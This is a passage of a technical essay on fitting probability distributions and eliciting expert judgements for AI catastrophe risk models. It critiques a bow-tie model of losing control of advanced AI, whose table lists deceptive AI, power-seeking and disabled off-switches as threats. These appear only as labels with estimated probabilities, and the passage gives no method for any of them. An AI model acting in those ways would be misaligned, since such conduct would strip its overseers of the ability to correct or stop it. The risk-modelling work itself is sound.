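The density of a logit-normal always falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, call this the main contrast with the beta distribution, whose density can rise without limit there. The logit-normal with a median of 10% and σ = 1 has 0.8% of its weight below a probability of 1%, and only about one part in 800,000 below 0.1%. Beta(0.8, 7.2) has 12.6% and 2% of its weight below those two thresholds. Unless σ is large, the logit-normal gives too little weight to very small probabilities for a modeller who thinks a step may turn out to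 be practically impossible.

A large σ has its own surprise, because the curve can develop a second peak. Setting the slope of the density to zero gives an equation for the peaks:

logit(p) = σ²(2p − 1) + μ

The right-hand side is a straight line in p with slope 2σ², and the left-hand side is a curve whose slope is at least 4. If 2σ² is 4 or less, the two can meet only once, so a second peak requires σ² above 2, or σ above 1.41. When they meet three times, the outer two points are peaks and the middle one is a dip.

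With a median of 50%, the distribution has two peaks whenever σ exceeds 1.41. The 90% interval at σ = 1.41 runs from 8.9% to 91.1%, so somebody who enters an interval of 5% to 95% to express ignorance gets a curve with peaks near both ends. When the median is further from 50%, a second peak requires a larger σ. With a median of 10%, σ must exceed 2.34, which corresponds to a 90% interval from about 0.2% to 84%.

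Frederic and Lad warn against using a very large σ to represent vague knowledge. With μ = 0 and σ = 10, about 65% of the weight lies below 1% or above 99%, so the modeller is claiming that the step is probably either almost impossible or almost certain. As σ grows with the mean held fixed, the distribution approaches a coin toss between 0 and 1.

DistributionFits' *LogitNormal distribution*, a documentation page for a package in the programming language Julia, describes a function that finds the widest logit-normal curve with a single peak at a chosen place. It should be used with care because the peak may be far from the median. For a peak at 10%, the widest such curve has σ = 1.59 and a median of 46%, which would probably surprise a person who said "most likely 10%".

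### Drawing correlated steps

If a modeller thinks several steps' probabilities tend to be high or low together, independent beta distributions can't express it. With logit-normals, the modeller draws the logits from a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean and a standard deviation for each step and a correlation ρ for each pair. When every pair has the same positive correlation, the procedure is:

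1. Draw one shared value c from a standard normal distribution, and a separate value eᵢ for each step.
2. Set each step's logit to xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ(√ρ c + √(1−ρ) eᵢ).
3. Convert each logit to a probability and multiply the probabilities.

The shared value c stands for whatever would move all the steps at once, such as the general difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Each step keeps the distribution it would have had alone. The effect on the product can be large, as in this example with six steps that each have a mean of 50% and σ = 1:

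| Correlation between the logits | Mean product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% |

Few people have an intuition for a correlation of 0.5 between two logits, but they can say how much learning one probability would change their estimate of another. Suppose the modeller learned that the first step's probability was 83.8%, its 95th percentile. With ρ = 0.5, the median for the second step should rise from 50% to 69%. If the modeller would raise it only to 60%, ρ is about 0.25. The question has to be about the inputs as the modeller entered them, because conditional probabilities may already include this evidence.

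The correlation between the probabilities is slightly weaker than the correlation between their logits. For pairs with a mean of 60%, Frederic and Lad calculated that a correlation of 0.5 between the logits gives a correlation between the probabilities of 0.492 when σ = 1 and 0.458 when σ = 2.5. They also note that if all K steps have the same correlation with one another, it can't be below −1/(K−1), or −0.2 for six steps, because six quantities can't all move in opposite directions.

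Beta distributions can also be correlated, with more work. One way is to join them with a copula. *Logistic-Beta Processes for Dependent Random Probabilities with Beta Marginals* (Lee, Zito and colleagues, 2024) offers another method that is easier to update with data, but it gives every probability the same α and β, so it can't represent most chains of unlike steps. It also limits how low the correlation can go when α and β are unequal. By the paper's formula, the logits of two Beta(0.8, 7.2) steps would have a correlation of at least 0.27, so the method couldn't make the steps independent.

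The same approach extends to branches whose probabilities must sum to 1. Aitchison and Shen (1980) formally describe this family in *Logistic-Normal Distributions*. A modeller picks one branch as a reference and, for each other branch, draws the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the reference's. Suppose an AI incident could be minor, a serious accident or serious misuse, with minor as the reference. If the two draws are −1.5 and −2.5, the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 0.223 : 0.082, and dividing each number by their total gives 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%.

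The logistic-normal distribution allows more freedom than the Dirichlet in how the branches vary together. *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2 (2024)* explains that every pair of branches in a Dirichlet must be negatively correlated. A modeller might instead believe that if serious accidents are more common than expected, serious misuse will be too, and minor incidents less common. The logistic-normal can represent that belief, but the mean of each branch again has no simple formula, so the modeller must simulate to check it.

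### Converting a beta into a logit-normal

The two families never coincide exactly, but there is a standard way to find the logit-normal closest to a given beta, which goes back to Aitchison and Shen's work. It gives the logit-normal the same mean and variance on the logit scale:

μ = ψ(α) − ψ(β), σ² = ψ′(α) + ψ′(β)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a whole number n, ψ(n) equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). The trigamma function, ψ′, is the slope of ψ. Most statistical software includes both.

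This is the closest match in the sense that it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over draws from the beta, of the logarithm of the ratio of the beta's density to the logit-normal's (Martínez-Minaya and Rue, 2023, *A flexible Bayesian tool for CoDa mixed models*). *Optimal Gaussian approximations to the posterior for log-linear models with Diaconis-Ylvisaker priors* (2015) contains a proof. The only part of that logarithm that depends on μ and σ is ln σ + (logit(p) − μ)²/(2σ²), whose average is smallest when μ and σ² are the mean and variance of logit(p) under the beta.

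For Beta(2, 8), μ is 0.423 − 2.016 = −1.593 and σ² is 0.645 + 0.133 = 0.778, so σ is 0.88. Matching the beta's median and 95th percentile instead gives a noticeably different curve:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 8) | 4.1% | 18.0% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Logit-normal, matching the logit's mean and variance | 4.5% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 20.0% |
| Logit-normal, matching the median and 95th percentile | 6.0% | 18.0% | 42.9% | 20.3% |

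Here the means barely differ, so a model of independent steps would give almost the same risk with any of the three. The match is worse when α is small. On the logit scale, Beta(0.8, 7.2) has a long left tail of tiny probabilities. The formula therefore gives a σ of 1.56, and because a normal distribution is symmetric, this lengthens the upper tail too. Converting raises the 95th percentile from 30.6% to 42.7% and the mean from 10% to 11.1%. Over six such steps, the converted model would give 1.8 times the original risk. A modeller who needs correlated steps but wants to keep the betas would do better to join them with a copula than to convert them.

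### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

People asked for a probability sometimes answer 0% or 100%, neither of which has a finite logit. Anyone who fits logit-normals to survey answers, or averages the answers as odds, has to decide how to handle these values.

Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, reasoning that the respondents meant "almost completely certain". That is probably true of most of them. But Bates left all other answers alone, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% (a logit of 6.9) counted as more certain than one who wrote 100% (changed to 99%, a logit of 4.6). Bates acknowledged that this was inelegant but expected it to make little difference to the simulation. That expectation is reasonable for high answers when a simulation draws them directly, since 99% and 100% have nearly the same effect on a product. It is less safe near 0%, where 1% is 100 times 0.01%, and it is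 unsafe for a fitted curve.

In an invented example, five answers to one question are 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. An analyst replaces the 0% with a small number, then sets μ and σ to the mean and standard deviation of the five logits.

| Replacement for 0% | σ | Fitted median | Fitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.59 | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 5.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.47 | 3.8% | 20.4% |

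The smaller the probability that replaces the answer of zero, the higher the fitted mean. An extremely low answer increases σ, which stretches both tails, and the upper tail affects the mean far more. All three fits have means above 15%, the plain average of the five answers, and the overestimate is largest when the smallest value replaces the answer from the person who thought the step impossible.

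The best remedy is to ask anyone who answered 0% whether they meant less than 1 in 100, less than 1 in 10,000 or impossible. A survey can include this follow-up question. If the respondents can't be reached, the right treatment depends on what they probably meant by zero.

If people were rounding to whole percentages, 0% means anything below 0.5%, and 100% means anything above 99.5%. Statisticians call such answers censored. The analyst can choose the μ and σ that make the whole set of answers most probable, using the probability of a value below 0.5% for the answer of 0%. For the five answers above, this gives a median of about 7%, a σ of about 2.0 and a mean of about 16%. Five answers are too few to estimate the curve reliably, but this method avoids inventing a number for the zero. The analyst could instead fit the curve to the middle percentiles of the answers, which depend on the zero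 being the lowest answer but not on how low it is.

If some respondents really meant that the step is impossible, a logit-normal cannot represent their answers, because it gives no weight to exactly 0. The analyst can instead use a mixture, with a stated chance that the step is impossible and a logit-normal for the remaining cases. Adding a 10% chance of impossibility to the curve with a mean of 13.4% lowers the mean to 12.0%. Stating the 10% separately also lets readers dispute it.

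An analyst who still prefers to recode should at least preserve the order of the answers, replacing 100% with a value above the next-highest answer. The analyst should also rerun the model with several replacement values. If the estimated risk changes much between them, it depends on the analyst's choice of replacement value, which no respondent gave.

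## One judgement fitted with each distribution

Suppose an expert's estimate of a step's probability has a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 36.6%. A beta distribution and a logit-normal can both match these figures exactly, and their means are almost equal, at 13.2% and 13.4%. For a single event, the choice between them hardly matters. But if the same danger recurs 50 times, the beta gives about a 12% chance of escaping it every time, and the logit-normal gives about 6%.

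Few analysts check for differences like this. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviewed 41 publications on expert judgement in clinical trials and found only one that compared several fitted distributions, although the SHELF method recommends doing so. Analysts often seem to have kept a distribution that fitted badly because it made the mathematics easier.

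### Four curves from two answers

The modeller fits a normal distribution to these answers by entering a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, which puts the 95th percentile at 36.6% before any cutoff. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one event in 50 exposures that all share the same unknown probability, p.

| Form | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that p is below 1% | At least one event in 50 exposures |
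|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 6.58) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 36.6% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 88% |
| Logit-normal, μ = −2.20, σ = 1.00 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 0.8% | 94% |
| Clipped normal | 0% | 10.0% | 36.6% | 12.6% | 28.9% | 69% |
| Truncated normal | 1.7% | 15.5% | 39.0% | 17.3% | 2.8% | 94% |
| p known to be 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

In a chain of six independent steps like this one, the overall risk depends only on the mean of each step's distribution. The risk is 5.3 in a million with the beta, 5.8 with the logit-normal and 4.1 with the clipped normal. The truncated normal gives 27 in a million, about five times the beta's figure. Discarding the negative draws moves its median to 15.5%, so the curve no longer matches what the expert said. A truncated normal can match both of the expert's answers, but only if the modeller centres the original curve near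 −50%, a value few modellers would think to enter.

### The half of the curve nobody asked about

The 50 exposures might be 50 companies deploying similar AI systems with the same unknown chance p of disaster. If p is 10%, the chance that all 50 avoid disaster is only 0.5%. That chance rises to 8% if p is 5%, 61% if p is 1%, and 95% if p is 0.1%. The overall chance of avoiding disaster therefore comes almost entirely from low values of p. Under the beta, about 95% of it comes from values below 5%, and less than 1% comes from values above the median.

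The expert's answers put half the weight below 10% but give very little information about how to spread it there. If that half were all at 0, the chance of at least one event could be as low as 50%. If it were all just below 10%, the chance could be as high as 99.7%. The beta's 88% and the logit-normal's 94% both lie within that range, and they differ because the two curves have different formulas.

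Asking experts one more question would help a good deal. Graziadio and Wilson asked their experts for a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, and compared beta distributions fitted to all three answers with ones fitted to only the most likely value and the 95th percentile. The fits to two answers had wider intervals. They chose the 95th percentile over the 5th for the shorter version because they thought experts could more easily consider what happens to most patients than to a small proportion. That is reasonable for a single treatment decision, but the 5th percentile is more useful for a danger that recurs.

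The upper tail can cause similar trouble when data arrive. Two distributions that match on everything the analyst checked can still update very differently after a surprising result. Kelly and colleagues also tried a logit-normal for their pump, with the same mean and 95th percentile as the beta. Its 99.9th percentile was about 3%, compared with about 1% for the beta. After more than three failures in 50 attempts, the logit-normal's mean moved close to the observed failure rate, while the beta's stayed far below it.

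### Uniform, triangular and log-uniform distributions

A uniform distribution gives equal density to every value between two limits. To match a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 36.6%, it would have to run from −19.6% to 39.6%, so it can't represent this judgement. It suits a quantity that has real limits and no reason to favour any value between them, but step probabilities are rarely like that.

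A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from a minimum a to a most likely value m, then falls in a straight line to a maximum b. Its mean is (a + m + b)/3. It can't fit the example either, because with a median of 10% and no negative values, its 95th percentile can be at most 26.5%.

The triangular distribution's mean is also more sensitive to the limits than the PERT distribution's. With limits of 0 and 1 and a most likely value of 1%, the triangular mean is 33.7%, nearly twice PERT's 17.3%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses PERT for quantities without natural upper limits, such as the number of attackers. Its software searches for the limits that best fit each expert's stated range, rather than treating the expert's highest plausible value as an absolute maximum.

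Another danger is confusing the most likely value with the median. If an expert answers 20%, 40% and 80%, a triangular distribution from 20% to 80% with its peak at 40% puts two-thirds of its weight above 40%. Values above the peak are therefore twice as likely as values below it, not three times as likely, as Kantor states. Kantor suggests asking for the median instead and drawing a "soft triangle" with half its weight on each side of it. The density rises in a straight line on the shorter side and falls along a curve on the longer side. In this example, the density above 40% is proportional to the cube of the remaining distance to 80%.

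The soft triangle has a mean of 40.7%, and the ordinary triangle 46.7%. Over six such steps, the ordinary triangle gives 2.3 times the risk. Kantor suspects that many experts would give the same number whether the interviewer asked for the most likely value or the 50-50 point. If so, the same answers could produce more than double the estimated risk, depending on which question the interviewer asked.

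In a log-uniform distribution from a to b, the logarithm of p is uniform, so the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The median is √(ab), and the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a). A log-uniform distribution from 2.4% to 42.3% matches the expert's answers, with a mean of 13.8% and a 95% chance of at least one event in 50 exposures. But it gives zero probability to values of p below 2.4%, which the expert never said were impossible.

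A log-uniform distribution is more useful when someone knows only the rough order of magnitude. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses log-uniform distributions for two of its six inputs, including a growth rate. The growth rate's range extends by the same factor above and below the baseline, so the baseline is the median. For a probability, the lower limit needs its own justification. A log-uniform distribution from 0.01% to 100% has a median of 1% and a mean of 10.9%. Reducing the lower limit to 0.0001% reduces the median to 0.1% and the mean to 7.2%, although few people could explain why they chose one limit over the other.

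### Curves built from percentiles

The metalog distribution, which Tom Keelin published in 2016, can match three or more percentiles by adding as many terms as the answers require. For a probability, the three-term version is:

logit(p) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(y − 0.5)L, where L = ln(y/(1−y))

Here y is the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.95. To draw a value, the software picks y at random between 0 and 1 and calculates p. The first coefficient sets the median, the second sets the spread, and the third stretches one tail and shortens the other. All three can be found from a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile with simple algebra.

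Suppose the expert gives a 5th percentile of 0.5% as a third answer. The coefficients are then −2.197, 0.806 and −0.547, and the chance of at least one event in 50 exposures is 86%. If the expert had said 2% instead, the chance would be 94%. The mean is about 13% either way, so the third answer affects the risk over repeated exposures but barely changes the risk from a single exposure.

Some sets of answers don't produce a valid curve. The formula gives a negative density somewhere if, on the logit scale, the gap between the median and one outer percentile is more than about seven times the gap on the other side. With four or more terms, the modeller usually has to check for negative densities with software or on a chart.

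A simpler method spreads the weight evenly within each interval between the stated percentiles. With answers of 0.5%, 10% and 36.6%, 5% of the weight goes between 0 and 0.5%, 45% between 0.5% and 10%, 45% between 10% and 36.6%, and 5% between 36.6% and 100%. This matches every answer, but its mean is 16.3%, mostly because it spreads the top 5% of the weight up to 100%.

### A chosen chance that the step is impossible

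A mixture can make the step impossible in a chosen share of draws and still match the expert's two answers. If that share is 10%, the logit-normal for the remaining draws needs μ = −2.06 and σ = 0.95.

| Curves that match both original answers | Mean | Chance that p is below 1% | At least one event in 50 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 2.4% to 42.3% | 13.8% | 0% | 95% |
| Metalog with a 5th percentile of 2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 94% |
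| Metalog with a 5th percentile of 0.5% | 13.1% | 8.9% | 86% |
| Logit-normal with a 10% chance that the step is impossible | 13.1% | 10.4% | 86% |

The clipped normal puts 26.8% of its weight at exactly 0 here, an unintended result of its standard deviation. The chance of an event therefore can't exceed 73.2%, however many exposures there are.

The difference matters more as evidence accumulates. After 50 exposures without an event, someone using the mixture should raise their probability that the step is impossible from 10% to 70%. Someone using the clipped normal would have to raise it to 86%, even though they never decided that the step might be impossible.

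### A model of losing control, with a narrow range

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) shows how much the treatment of inputs can affect the results of a complete model. It puts the median probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is much narrower than the 10% to 80% range from another expert survey the paper cites.

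The model uses a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right and barriers along each path. It calculates the probability of losing control through each threat by multiplying the threat's probability by each barrier's probability of failure. It then adds the results for the six threats.

| Threat | Lowest, most likely and highest probability | Most likely failure probability of each barrier | Product of the most likely values |
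|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself) | 10%, 15%, 20% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment methods 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 12%, 18%, 25% | Safety testing 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive AI | 15%, 20%, 30% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 2.7% |
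| Permanent lock-in of bad values | 8%, 12%, 18% | Oversight 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 1.5% |
| Disabled off-switches | 10%, 14%, 20% | Hardware failsafes 65%, backup switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 5%, 10%, 15% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | | | **12.4%** |

All the inputs have triangular distributions. For several threats, the distribution extends further above the most likely value than below it, so the mean is higher than the most likely value. The mean total is 12.9%. Adding the paths' probabilities assumes that no two threats succeed together, but treating the threats as independent would lower the total only to 12.2%.

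The ranges are narrow for such uncertain quantities. Each of the 17 barriers has a range of ten percentage points either side of its most likely value. The distribution for containment, for example, runs from 50% to 70%, and a beta distribution that concentrated would need about 143 imagined trials. According to the paper's notes, many of these ranges have no direct source and were inferred from general remarks in the literature.

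Independent sampling narrows the result further. Each path has a standard deviation of roughly a fifth of its mean. When the model adds six independent paths, high draws on some tend to offset low draws on others, so the total's standard deviation is about an eleventh of its mean. The table shows each effect separately, using intervals recalculated from the published inputs.

| How the model draws its inputs | Approximate 90% interval |
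|---|---|
| As reported | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Published ranges, with all 23 inputs independent | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| The same, but with one draw for each barrier that appears under several threats | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| Barrier ranges three times as wide, with all inputs independent | 9% to 17% |
| Published ranges, with every input at the same percentile in each run | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Barrier ranges three times as wide, with every input at the same percentile | 2% to 43% |

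The recalculated independent interval is almost as narrow as the reported one, though the difference is larger than chance variation between runs would explain. With 1,000 runs, random error in each end of the interval is only about 0.1 percentage points, so a million runs would give a similarly narrow interval. Replacing the triangular distributions with uniform ones over the same ranges would widen the interval by about 40%.

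The assumption that the inputs are independent affects the interval most. Tripling the barrier ranges widens the interval from about 4 points to 8, while linking the published inputs completely widens it to 17. Complete linkage is an extreme assumption, since containment could be easy even if international governance fails. But some linkage is hard to avoid, because "alignment methods" appear under three threats, and a discovery that they work badly would raise the risk from all three. In a similar case, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses each draw of its shared growth rate in both ratios it calculates, so a low draw raises both.

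The bow-tie paper acknowledges that it models no correlation and that failures might cascade, but it still presents the narrow interval as a sign that the results are robust under its assumptions. Its own sensitivity test suggests otherwise. Setting all six threats to their lowest values together gives a risk of 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%. Both are well outside the 90% interval, even though the test leaves every barrier at its base value.

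Dependence between the inputs has much less effect on the central estimate, because the input ranges are so narrow. With every input at the same percentile, the mean rises only from 12.9% to about 13.6%. A separate problem is that the notes for the alignment barrier cite a one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, which concerns the final outcome and not the failure of one barrier. Because the inputs are based partly on estimates of the final outcome, the model's agreement with those estimates is weak support for the model.

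In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system good at writing malware will probably also be good at avoiding detection. But ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations, and the bow-tie model's 23 have 253. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling all of them could add more uncertainty than it removes, and see this as a reason to use fewer inputs. A modeller could instead link the inputs through one shared factor, then report the interval with that factor absent, moderate and strong.

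### Matching the form to the evidence

| Form | Evidence it suits | Questions it suits | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single number, the mean | A considered probability for each step | The risk of one event with independent steps | Whether each probability is conditional on the earlier steps |
| Beta | Counts from comparable cases | Estimates that will change as more cases arrive | The number of imagined trials and the weight below 1% |
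| Logit-normal | Judgements about odds, or a median and one outer percentile | Models whose steps rise and fall together | The mean, and whether the lower tail is too thin |
| Normal | A rate measured in a large sample | Sampling error in that rate | That both bounds are at least three standard deviations away |
| Uniform | Firm limits and no reason to favour any value between them | Rough tests of how much an input matters | Whether the limits are real |
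| Triangular or PERT | A lowest, most likely and highest value | Quick models of quantities with real limits | The mean, and whether the expert meant the mode or the median |
| Log-uniform | Knowledge of the order of magnitude only | Rough tests across several orders of magnitude | How much the result depends on the floor |
| Metalog | Three or more percentiles | Repeated dangers and the chance of crossing a threshold | That the curve is valid and the expert accepts its mean |
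| Mixture with weight at 0 | A specific reason to think the step may be impossible | Repeated dangers and learning from a safe record | Whether the modeller can defend the chosen weight |

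## Asking an expert for a range

An expert might say that a probability is about 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 25% and a 60% chance that the true value lies in that range. A beta distribution that matches these answers has a mean of 21% if the 10% is the expert's most likely value, 14% if it is the median and 10% if it is the mean. Over six independent steps, the choice between these interpretations changes the estimated risk by a factor of nearly 100. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts while limiting known biases, and a good one includes resolving such ambiguities before anyone runs a model.

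### From a question to a curve

Oakley, in *Expert elicitation*, describes two difficulties. The expert needs help to think carefully about uncertainty, and the analyst needs to build a full distribution from a few simple judgements. Suppose the quantity is the share of companies using a certain kind of AI agent that will suffer a serious incident within a year. A well-run elicitation goes roughly like this:

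1. Define the event and its conditions. "Serious" needs a threshold, such as losses above $1 million, and the question should state which companies count and who would count the incidents. For a step in a catastrophe model, it must also state that the earlier steps have happened.
2. Let the expert look into the evidence and answer privately.
3. Ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then the best guess.
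4. Ask how likely the range is to contain the true value.
5. Fit a curve and show the expert what it implies, including figures the expert never gave.
6. Let the experts compare answers and reasons, then revise privately.

Defining the event clearly is difficult. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperatures and starfish numbers. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, and the facilitator had to clarify them after the first round. Discussion also exposed mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish for each two-minute survey of a reef, then rechecked the data and changed the answer to 0.6.

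Experts give the extremes first because a best guess acts as an anchor, and people who have already said 10% tend to adjust too little from it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues add in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that starting with the extremes makes experts consider the evidence for unusual values. They also use "plausible" and "realistic" in the questions to discourage experts from giving the safe but uninformative answers of 0% and 100%.

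Experts can also anchor on the evidence they are given. The guide recommends holding back background information until the discussion, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and sources. Murray and colleagues instead gave their experts base rates and incident reports at the start. An expert who has the base rate may barely move from it, but one without it may rely on an incident recently in the news, which psychologists call judgement by availability.

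Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether an expert would accept false probabilities. They gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three, and warned that some values might be false. The specialist objected to all three. They had raised one of these from 50% to 85%, and the specialist suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the warning probably made the specialist more alert. Nobody knows whether the specialist would have said 50% without seeing a number first.

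### SHELF and IDEA

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of documents, templates and software. Each expert first makes private judgements, then the group discusses them with a facilitator and agrees on a single distribution. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) explains that the group aims for consensus, but the experts don't have to pretend that they now hold the same view. They try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) treats this idea as central to the group stage.

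In SHELF, experts give points on a distribution, so each answer has an exact meaning. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a UK government guide, covers four ways to obtain these points. The example answers here are for the share of companies that suffer an incident.

| Technique | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Gives the value that the share is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way | 10%, then 5% and 18% |
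| Tertile | Gives two values that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts | 7% and 15% |
| Probability | Gives the chance that the share is above or below a stated value | A 20% chance that it is above 25% |
| Roulette | Places chips in columns on a chart, with each chip worth the same probability | Six of 20 chips between 5% and 10%, which means a 30% chance |

O'Hagan suggests the tertile, bisection and roulette methods for individuals, and the probability method for the group.

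IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Its developers began work on it after the Australian government asked for better judgements about biosecurity. Experts investigate the question and answer privately, then discuss the anonymous results to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate after the discussion. The analyst then combines the answers mathematically.

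| | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | Percentiles, probabilities or chips | Lowest, highest and best guess, usually with a confidence level |
| Purpose of the discussion | To agree on one distribution | To test reasons and remove misunderstandings |
| Final result | The group's distribution | An average of the second-round answers |
| Fitting a curve | Part of the procedure | Optional, with no standard method |
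| Usual setting | A workshop with a facilitator | A workshop, or email over several weeks |

SHELF has a clear advantage for a modeller who needs a distribution, because nobody has to interpret the answers afterwards. It also handles quantities that depend on each other. In the "extension method", which O'Hagan's *SHELF* lists among the additions in version 4, experts judge one quantity conditional on another. For example, they might give a distribution for how hard it is to align AI, then one for the chance of a disaster if alignment turns out to be easy and another if it turns out to be hard. This is more natural than asking them for a correlation between two logits.

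IDEA is cheaper and easier to arrange for busy experts in different countries. It also uses more familiar language, which matters because AI experts may never have thought about percentiles. Few modellers use either type of tool. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, attribute this partly to software that doesn't connect to the programs people use to build models, and partly to a lack of convincing success stories.

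### The fourth question

IDEA's fourth question is how confident the expert is that the range contains the true value. The answer should be between 50% and 100%, since a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the true value is probably outside the range. If an expert answers 70% on ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value.

This works for the share of companies that suffer an incident, which will have a true value, but it works badly for an event that can happen only once, such as humans losing control of AI, because there is no true probability for the range to capture. For single events, IDEA therefore drops the fourth question, and experts give only a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used this shorter version to get estimates of how likely particular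 social science findings were to replicate.

Dropping the question avoids the confusion, but the analyst then doesn't know what the range means. The lowest plausible probability could be the expert's 1st percentile or their 20th. A modeller who wants a distribution for a one-off step could instead ask how far the expert's own belief might move: "Suppose you learned everything that researchers will discover about alignment in the next five years. How likely is it that your probability would then be below 5%? How likely is it that it would be above 30%?" These questions are hard but answerable, and an analyst can fit a curve directly to the answers.

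### What a "best guess" may mean

IDEA doesn't define the best guess. Hemming and colleagues say it could be a mean, median or mode, and that an analyst who fits a distribution should choose an interpretation, document it and explain it to the experts. The choice has a large effect when the distribution is lopsided, as it usually is near 0. Each beta distribution in this table puts 60% of its weight between 3% and 25%, as the expert at the start of the section did.

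| Meaning of the 10% | Distribution | Median | Mean | Weight below 3% | Weight above 25% | Mean product of six such steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Beta(1.5, 5.5) | 19% | 21% | 5% | 35% | 97 in a million |
| Median | Beta(0.8, 4.9) | 10% | 14% | 21% | 19% | 8 in a million |
| Mean | Beta(0.74, 6.65) | 7% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 1 in a million |

Treating 10% as the mode attributes views to the expert that they may not hold. The resulting curve gives the probability more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding the "highest plausible" value, but only a one-in-twenty chance of being below the lowest. The expert said that 40% of the weight lay outside the range, but not how it was split. Asking one more question would settle this, "If the true value is outside your range, is it more likely to be above or below?" If the expert answers "equally likely", the distribution in the middle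 row roughly matches their view.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats the best guess as the mode, citing research that people tend to report the most likely value and find it easier to judge. That may be right for a quantity such as the success rate of a type of attack. For a one-off event, the best guess is presumably the expert's probability of the event, which should be the mean of the distribution. If an expert's best guess was 10% and the fitted distribution had a mean of 21%, the expert would probably object.

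### Widening a 60% range to 90%

Because experts in an IDEA exercise choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale before comparing them. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues used a linear rule:

new distance from the best guess = old distance × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

Going from 60% to 90% confidence multiplies each distance from the best guess by 1.5. For the expert who gave 3%, 10% and 25%, the new low is 10% − 1.5 × 7 points = −0.5%, and the new high is 10% + 1.5 × 15 points = 32.5%. The low end is impossible, so the analyst has to cut it off at 0, as the reef study did with impossible values. At these confidence levels, the rule produces a negative number whenever the lowest value is less than a third of the best guess, which is common for small probabilities.

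Cutting the range off at 0 also sets the 5th percentile to exactly 0, which the analyst can't match when fitting a beta or logit-normal distribution.

Rescaling on the logit scale keeps both ends of the range between 0 and 1, but the result depends on the multiplier. A factor of 1.5 is correct only if the expert's belief is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, out to the new limits. For a normal curve, which thins out in the tails, the correct factor is 1.95, because the middle 60% extends 0.84 standard deviations either way and the middle 90% extends 1.645. Multiplying by 1.5 would capture only 79% of a normal curve instead of 90%.

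| How the analyst widens the range | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 on probabilities (the linear rule) | −0.5% to 32.5%, cut to 0% to 32.5% |
| Factor of 1.5 on logits | 1.6% to 36.6% |
| Factor of 1.95 on logits | 0.9% to 49% |
| Beta distribution with a median of 10% and 60% of its weight between 3% and 25% | 0.5% to 42% |

The expert's answers are the same in every row, but the upper end of the range varies from 32.5% to 49%. The linear rule gives the narrowest range, which is a drawback because the procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

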